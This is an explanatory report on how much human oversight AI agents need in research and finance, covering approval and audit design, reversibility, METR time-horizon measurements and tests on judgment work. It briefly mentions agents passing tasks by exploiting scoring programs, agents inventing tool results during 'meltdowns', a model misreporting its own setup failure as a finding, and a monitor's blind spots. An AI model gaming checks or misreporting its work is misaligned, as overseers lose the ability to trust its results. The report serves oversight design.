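# How much human oversight autonomous AI agents need in scientific research and finance

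## What does it mean for an agent to run a workflow, and what can a person oversee?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, choosing each step itself. A chatbot only answers questions, but an agent built on the same model can search a database, write and run a program, edit a file or send a payment, then use the result to decide what to do next. Scientists use agents to search the literature, analyse data and draft text, and some financial firms have begun to use them for tasks such as gathering data and moving funds. Human oversight means people checking this work before an action takes effect, while the agent is running or after it has finished.

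### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, carries out actions the model cannot perform alone, such as opening a file or paying a bill.

Suppose the goal is to add up a company's unpaid invoices for March. The harness sends the model the goal, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request, for example to search a mailbox for attachments. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back. The model then makes another request, perhaps to open the first attachment, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with an answer instead. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve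 a goal". Developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The model only produces requests, which separate software carries out, so someone can add a check between the two. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends building checks into the software itself, especially for riskier actions. For example, a payment tool that will not run without a person's approval works even if the model ignores a written instruction to ask before paying, so long as the agent has no other way to make payments.

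Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems in which programmers fix the path in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In ordinary business and scientific usage, "workflow" has a broader meaning and refers to a linked series of steps from collecting data to a result that someone uses. An agent can run all or part of such a workflow. According to IMDA, most business systems combine fixed rules in some places with some freedom for the agent in others.

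Many financial firms started more cautiously, with "copilots", software that drafts or suggests while an employee takes the final action. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market survey for the nonprofit FinRegLab, contrasts copilots with agents that can act without a person at each step. An employee signs off on an agent's actions only if someone deliberately builds that step into the workflow.

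### Where errors enter and when they become costly

The running example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is a research workflow that starts with a request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

The agent has to turn this into a question that data can answer, such as whether wages changed in occupations that use AI heavily. If it settles on employment when the user cared about wages, its work may be competent but answer the wrong question. Next it downloads data, and it may pick an outdated release or a series whose definition changed halfway through. It then cleans the data by removing duplicates, joining tables and dealing with gaps. Suppose it deletes every row with a missing wage, and small firms leave that field blank more often than large ones. The study then over-represents large firms, but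 the later code still runs and the charts look normal. In the analysis, the agent may try several methods and keep the one with the most striking result, and in the write-up it may add a reference that does not exist. Vivek Natarajan, a research lead quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), points out that a single invented claim deep in a long output can invalidate all of it.

Most mistakes in this workflow are easy to undo while the work stays on the researcher's own computer, because someone can correct the data-cleaning step and rerun the later steps. A mistake becomes harder to undo with each later step that relies on it, and much harder once a journal publishes the result or a ministry acts on it. A few errors are serious immediately, such as overwriting the only copy of the raw data or uploading confidential records to an outside service.

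A finance workflow has the same structure. An agent collects supplier invoices from a mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order and a delivery record, posts it to the ledger (which releases it for payment) and reports the month's spending. It may read €4,000 as €40,000, or collect the same invoice twice, once as an email and once as a scan. A forged message may cause it to change a supplier's bank details. It may match an invoice to the wrong order, or post a repair as the purchase of a new machine, and any error in the ledger then carries over into the report. Correcting a figure before posting takes seconds. Afterwards the accountant has to add a reversing entry, and once the bank has sent the money, the company depends on the recipient to return it.

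In both cases, a step can be right given its input and still produce a wrong result. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Similarly, Quick and colleagues say that validating each component in isolation may not show how the whole system will behave.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

A company could oversee an agent that processes a €40,000 invoice in several ways. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent prepares the posting and a member of the accounts staff must accept it before it enters the ledger. Under monitoring, the agent posts the invoice itself while a person or another program watches and can stop the run, for instance if forty invoices from one supplier go through in a minute. In an audit, someone checks the invoice against the order and the delivery record after it has been posted, either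 as part of a check of every invoice or as part of a sample. A checkpoint is a set place in the workflow where work stops until it has passed a check. For example, the company might require the amounts to agree before an invoice moves from matching to posting, and either a person or a program could check this.

Prior approval requires a reviewer to check every item while the agent waits. Monitoring is better at catching a strange pattern than one plausible mistake, and IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for anyone to step in before harm occurs. Auditing a sample takes little effort, but an error has already taken effect by the time anyone finds it.

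IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones (such as payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages), and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. In one of IMDA's cases, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how severe an error could be, whether the action could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, including changes to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a ledger), the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

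It matters a lot which decisions need the user's approval. Feng and colleagues describe five roles for the user, from operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help, to observer, who can only read the logs and press an off-switch. In the second most autonomous of these, the user is an approver. When they apply this role to the request about generative AI, the agent asks for login details and for confirmation of the report's format, but it chooses the datasets itself. A user could approve every request and never see the choice of datasets, which is the one most likely to spoil the answer. Approvals triggered by access rights protect accounts and money but do much less for the quality of an analysis.

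### Ability, permission and responsibility

People discussing oversight often confuse how capable an agent is, how much it is allowed to do alone, and who is responsible for the result. Capability is how well the agent does the work. Evaluators sometimes express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent can be expected to complete at a stated success rate.

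Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and they treat it as the developer's choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They accept that capability influences autonomy in practice, which makes sense because people stop checking work that is usually right. But knowing that a model is better is not enough to decide how much checking to remove.

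People can also limit what an agent's tools allow it to do, which IMDA calls its "action-space" and distinguishes from its autonomy. An invoice agent that can read the ledger but not write to it cannot post a wrong entry, however freely it plans its own work. Restricting tools this way can replace much human review.

Responsibility stays with people and organisations under all of these settings. IMDA says so directly, and Eren and Perez (2025) argue in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that papers should name the humans who supervised each AI contribution and should not list an AI as an author. Someone can therefore be answerable for a step they never saw, and a name on the result does not mean that anyone checked it.

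### Work that a rule can check

A task is verifiable if a program or a fixed rule can mark its result right or wrong. Software is the usual example, because developers can run automated tests on it. A computer can also check a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. A judgment task has no quick, clear test of success. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is harder to apply to judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

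The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, agents will tend to be strongest at tasks that are easy to check, and human reviewers will be left with the work that is hardest to review.

But judgment tasks differ in why they are hard to verify. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks that can be verified with enough time or money from the rest. A proposed drug target belongs in the first group because a laboratory can test it, though the cells need time to grow. It may never be clear whether a research question was worth asking.

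Real workflows mix the two kinds, often within one step. A program can confirm that an invoice's lines add up to its total and that the order number exists. It takes judgment to decide whether the work was done properly, or whether a repair should count as an investment. Passing a test also proves only what the test covers. A forged invoice with consistent figures will pass the arithmetic check. Similarly, Anthropic says that tests help verify that code functions, but people still need to review whether it fits the wider system.

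### Actions that someone can undo

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever took the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of past entries may meet only the first condition.

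They sort actions into five classes, each with a default rule for agents. The last column applies the classes to the invoice workflow.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default for the agent | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Reading an invoice |
| Restorable | Put back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft with saved versions |
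| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Posting an entry that a reversing entry can cancel |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Paying a supplier twice |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for it | Never act alone | Sending confidential accounts to an outsider |

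An undo command alone does not put an action in the restorable class. If an agent edits a shared file on Monday and a colleague adds a page on Tuesday, restoring Monday's saved copy also deletes the colleague's page. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), developers can always rewind an agent's accumulated information to an earlier point, but they can only partly roll back its changes to the outside world. After a rewind, the agent may have no record of a payment that the bank has already made.

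Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility does not measure harm, because an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious damage in the meantime. Reversal is also possible only for a limited time. A wrong ledger entry is easy to cancel until the payment goes out, so a monthly audit does not protect against such errors if payments go out every evening. Reversibility also helps only if someone checks for errors.

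### What there is to decide

Having a person approve every step takes time and doesn't reliably catch errors. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Reviewers who see a long run of good work may also begin to accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a simple model of the costs. Let $c_A$ be the cost of having an agent do a task, $w$ the wage it replaces, $c_H$ the cost of human verification and $B$ the budget for verification. When $c_A < w$ and $c_H < B$, automating the task saves money and the budget covers checking the result. When $c_A < w$ but $c_H > B$, automation still saves money but verification exceeds the budget, which creates a persistent incentive to automate the task without checking the result.

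In the model, each task is either practical to verify or not, but most organisations have more options. A finance team can let a program check the arithmetic, have a person approve only payments to new bank accounts and audit a sample of everything else. A research group can review the cleaning rules before the analysis starts and leave the formatting unchecked. Because each check takes time and will miss some errors, organisations have to decide which steps of a workflow need one, what form it should take and who should do it. For each step, that depends on how often the agent gets it wrong, whether a later check would find the mistake in time, and how the effort of review compares with the likely loss.

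## How does an agent's success depend on the length of the task?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. The size of that effect helps determine how much work an organisation can hand over at once before someone should check it. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the best-known measurements, which it calls time horizons. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

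### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the file of commands from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes close to an hour. One eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trades on past data. All the tasks are verifiable, because a program scores every answer.

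METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long, rather than the 75 an ordinary average would give, so one slow worker has less influence.

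The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR now runs it six times on each task, with a limit on time and on the amount of text in each run. METR's staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work (reward hacks) and correct their scores.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve for a single agent as

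$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the task length in human working time. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so an 80% chance gives odds of 4 to 1. The number $\alpha$ is higher for a stronger agent, and $\beta$ sets how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. Statisticians call this a logistic curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR reads off the 80% horizon in the same way.

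### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is no longer a leading model, but METR has described its results in unusual detail. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report.

Those two points determine the curve. At 137 minutes the odds of success are even, so their logarithm is zero. At 25 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so $\beta$ is 1.386 divided by 2.45, or about 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 36% chance of success on a task of four and a half hours and a 26% chance on one of eight hours.

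Most organisations would want an agent that posts invoices unattended to succeed much more than 80% of the time. At 99%, the odds of success are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 4.595. Dividing that by 0.565, the fall in log-odds each time the task length doubles, gives 8.1. Halving 137 minutes 8.1 times gives a task length of about half a minute.

METR does not report 99% horizons, for reasons that also make that half-minute figure unreliable. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be sensitive to broken tasks. If the scoring program for one task in a hundred rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

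METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of a little over two hours and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. These figures are also extrapolations, but they suggest that an agent that can often do a day and a half of skilled work may still fail about one in a hundred tasks that take only a few minutes.

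### What a time horizon does not measure

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long someone can safely leave the agent alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish or ruin a two-hour task in twenty or thirty minutes. An agent could also run all night on easy tasks that are all well below its horizon.

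The people METR times are also new to the task, more like freelance contractors than employees who know the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds in accounting, but if it did, a job that takes the regular accountant 20 minutes would be a task of 100 minutes to six hours on METR's scale. Managers who compared an agent's horizon with their own staff's times would then overestimate what the agent can do.

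Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a financial reconciliation an agent can manage. Even within software, the tasks in the suite are tidier than most real ones. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks after allowing for length, but were improving about as fast on them as on tidy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

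### How fast horizons have grown

In the first study, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached roughly 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with 228 tasks, estimates a shorter doubling time for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

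The update also showed how much the figures depend on which tasks are in the suite. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to chance variation between runs. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the estimated growth rate also increased.

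Models soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, also does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

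The interval is that wide for two main reasons. First, an agent near the top of the scale passes most of the tasks, which leaves few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. Second, the lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other 26. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last point on the original chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

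METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This makes it difficult to set oversight by the latest horizon, because the measurements are least certain for the newest models, which organisations are most likely to be considering.

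### How far to trust the figures

Two reanalyses from late 2026 tested different parts of the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Some are based on only a few attempts, and METR estimated the times for tasks nobody completed. Including this uncertainty widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But if all the recorded times were too high or too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes could then be anywhere from an hour and a half to a little over eight hours.

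The original study also based task lengths only on successful human attempts, though about half of the 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks failed. A task that many experts fail is probably harder than the times of the successful attempts suggest. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate barely changed, with doubling times moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, since the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

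Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling in task length makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They replaced the straight line this assumption implies with a flexible curve, fitted it to data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises in a nearly straight line. An agent therefore needs to improve much less to move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

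Their two alternative models predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. Their direct estimates of each AI model's ability, which weren't converted into minutes, also matched METR's chart almost perfectly after rescaling, so METR's ranking holds up well.

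The conversion into minutes is less reliable, especially at high success rates. The extrapolation from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to its 99% horizon of half a minute crosses most of the flat stretch, where a task's length is a weak predictor of how hard an agent will find it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the straight line may also break down for tasks of several days, where there could be another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

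These checks support comparing models and tracking the rate of progress, but they give much less support to a rule such as "let the agent work unchecked on anything under an hour".

### How small error rates add up

The usual explanation for why long tasks are harder is that each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a workflow has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If mistakes are independent of each other and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

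$$p^n$$

If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, an agent has an 82% chance of completing a 20-step workflow without error and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step one. For the 20-step workflow to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, failing only about once in 2,000 attempts.

The formula also shows how much checks along the way could help. If a program or a reviewer finds and fixes 80% of the mistakes after each step, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and the 20-step workflow succeeds 96% of the time instead of 82%. If the same check covers only ten of the steps, the workflow succeeds 89% of the time. Agents can correct some mistakes themselves, for instance by running a test and noticing that it fails. The simple formula leaves out such recovery, but Kwa and colleagues attribute much of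 the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

Errors compound in this way only when steps depend on each other. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them side by side. If an agent processes a thousand invoices and gets each one right 99% of the time, about ten will be wrong and an error-free batch is very unlikely, but someone can correct each mistake without touching the other invoices. In a data analysis, a mistake in the third step can spoil everything after it. An audit of finished items therefore suits invoice work, while a data analysis benefits more from a check before the later steps begin.

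### Whether mistakes are independent

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human working time), its chance of success would fall exponentially with the task's length. An agent with a 137-minute horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a 137-minute task and a 25% chance of completing a 274-minute one. The table compares this exponential decline with the logistic curve derived from GPT-5's two horizons.

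| Task length for a person | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

If an agent's failure rate were constant, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) would be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was five and a half times as long, and Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about five across the models they tested. So agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the compounding formula predicts from their 50% horizon.

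The choice of curve has little effect on how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both curves to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found that their model rankings agreed closely and their horizons were of a similar order of magnitude. It also notes that the logistic curve is a convenient shape and does not describe how an agent's reasoning fails. The choice matters more when deciding whether to let an agent work alone, because that decision depends on the ends of the table, where the two curves disagree most.

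One likely reason for the more gradual decline is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. For example, if half of all tasks were easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half were hard, with 95%, the agent would complete 67% of 20-step tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, 67% success over 20 steps would mean 13% over 100 steps. In the mixed set, the agent would complete 46% of 100-step tasks, because it would still complete most of the easy ones, though almost none of the hard ones.

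METR's repeated runs are consistent with this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, six runs would have given the same result every time on only about 3% of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. For 83% of the combinations of model and task, every run had the same result, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older example from τ-bench, a test that includes retail tasks. GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks on a single attempt and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts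 on only 2%.

These results show that tasks of the same length do not all have the same failure rate. They do not show whether steps within one task fail independently, because an agent that fails every time may be stuck at one step it cannot do or making different mistakes in each run. The results still affect how people should check the agent's work.

Running the agent again is a weak safeguard when its failures are consistent. If it misreads a certain supplier's invoices every time, three runs will agree on the wrong amount. When the wrong answers vary, disagreement between runs at least shows that something is wrong, but a majority vote will not produce the right answer. Consistent failures are easier to learn from, though. A reviewer who finds that the agent mishandles credit notes can send all of them to a person in future. A reviewer who saw only an average success rate of 50% would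 not know to do this.

Khanal and colleagues argue that mistakes within a run also cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent averages one mistake per 100 steps, or 0.2 per 20-step run. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of runs contain at least one. If they always come in groups of four, only 5% of runs are affected, but those runs are badly wrong. A reviewer who checks five steps at random, and recognises any mistake on sight, would catch at least one mistake in 72% of those bad runs, compared with 25% of runs that contain a single mistake. Spot checks within a run are therefore much better at catching an agent that makes repeated mistakes than one that makes a single mistake.

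### When longer tasks are not much harder

Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length in software engineering, web research and document processing. They wrote 396 tasks, 33 for each kind of work in each of four length groups, which ranged from under five minutes to two hours or more. They tested ten open-source models on the tasks, with three attempts per task under each of two set-ups, for a total of 23,392 runs.

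The main score gives partial credit. Each task consists of three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and the agent earns the weight of each subtask it completes correctly. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 in the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 in the longest. On document tasks, it barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71.

The longer document tasks were more demanding for a person. A short one converts a table from one file format to another, while a very long one combines five linked technical specifications into a single document and resolves the contradictions between them. But a task that takes a person longer does not always require more actions from an agent. Khanal and colleagues recorded human time and agent actions separately because their pilot study showed large differences between fields. A person may need two hours mainly to read the documents, whereas an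 agent can open each file in one action. The very long software tasks include moving a whole program to a newer version of its programming language, where many parts have to work together. The number of dependent steps plausibly reduces an agent's success more than the hours do, although the scores alone do not prove it.

Task length alone is therefore too crude a guide to how much checking an agent needs. The document agent started lower, at 0.74, and already needed checking on tasks of a few minutes. An organisation that reviewed only the agent's long tasks would miss a large share of its errors.

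A partial score is also a poor guide to whether the result is usable. One software task asks the agent to fix a program that queries its database too often. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data and fails the tests still scores 0.60. That score is useful if a programmer will finish the work, but it doesn't justify releasing the program unchecked.

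Khanal and colleagues also measured how much each model's success rate varied from task to task, among short tasks and among long ones. The variation was more than twice as large on long tasks for the strongest models, but at most about a quarter larger for the middle group. They see the larger increase as a sign of ability. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks and some of the long ones, while a weaker model fails most of the long ones, which leaves less room for variation. A better model may thus be harder to supervise on long work, because its user cannot assume either success or failure. The ranking of the models also changed with task length, so a test on half-hour tasks may pick the wrong model for two-hour ones.

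The second set-up added a memory of earlier steps to the usual loop of actions and results. On long tasks, this lowered the score or made no difference for all ten models. These were open-source models from early 2026 or before, and a better-designed memory might help. But the result is a reason not to assume that agents fail on long tasks only because they forget what they have done.

The strongest models were the most likely to have what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown, in which an agent stops making sensible progress and starts to repeat actions, contradict its earlier findings or invent tool results. This happened in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more prone to meltdowns because they attempt more ambitious plans. The researchers' detector flags a run when the mix of tools used in the last five actions suddenly becomes disorderly. A monitoring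 program could use this signal to stop the run before the agent does more damage.

However, an agent that repeatedly calls the same tool produces an orderly record, so the detector can miss one of the behaviours it is meant to find. It would also miss an agent that works through every step in order but uses the wrong dataset. This kind of monitor can catch an agent whose behaviour is visibly disordered, but someone still has to check whether an orderly run produced the right answer.

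## How well do agents do on real work that has no automatic check?

The time horizons in the previous section come mostly from tasks that a program can score. For much real work, a manager or colleague has to decide whether the result is good enough. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article criticising how people use METR's chart, notes that METR's own researchers list automatic scoring among five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. In 2026 several groups tested agents on work that people had to judge. Agents usually fell short of the human standard, though they did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended tasks.

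### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), its staff gave leading models tasks from their own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded the results against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In an earlier test by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. In October 2026, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

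The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. A program can check that a chart's numbers match the data, but checking whether the chart communicates well would be harder to automate.

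One error was more serious than a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own set-up had caused them.

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has room to finish, but 22% of its runs end without an answer and count as wrong, its score falls to about 55%. A model that writes at length would lose more than a concise one, so the ranking could change too. The result would look plausible in the final write-up, but anyone who opened a few of the failed runs would find them blank. Planning and interpreting the experiment took judgment, but a simple checkpoint between those steps would have caught this mistake. For example, a program could have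 stopped the work once 5% of runs came back empty.

Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failing score. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong and colleagues also suspect the models met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

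How much time an agent saves depends on which 35% is missing. Suppose an employee takes four hours to write a plan and one hour to check an agent's version. If the missing items account for 35% of the work, adding them takes 1.4 hours and the agent saves 1.6 hours overall. If they account for 80% of the work, adding them takes 3.2 hours, and the employee would have finished sooner without the agent.

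The kind of failure also affects how much human effort checking takes. In a comment on the article, a reader cites the Remote Labor Index, a test on 240 freelance projects in which the best agent automated only 2.5%. The comment gives results for GPT-5, from 2025, so that rate is out of date, but the breakdown of failures is still informative. About 46% involved work below a professional standard, which takes an expert to recognise. About 36% involved incomplete or malformed files, many of which a program could catch before a person reviews them.

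Epoch's average leaves out some work that agents already do well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay flat while agents take over more of the institute's work.

Newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that all six models tested in November fell short, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, another Epoch test. Epoch is a single institute with its own standards,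 so another employer might accept more or less of this work. Still, its results are a good reason not to reduce checking just because a model leads the benchmarks.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI models, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

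Two results on evaluation design in the same summary seem to conflict. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the bar is a minimum standard of quality, while "useful" means that a researcher would actually use the design, but the summary does not define the bar.

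The rating is better evidence of progress than the verdict on usefulness, which better indicates how much the designs would help METR today. Both require METR's researchers to read each design. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models, so their results may not apply to stronger models that companies have not released.

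The result on philosophical arguments matters for oversight because many organisations would like a second model to review the first one's work. If models are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, a reviewing model is a weak substitute for a person on this kind of work. It could still catch more obvious errors, such as a missing reference or a figure that does not match its source.

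### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies use agents every day on research that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

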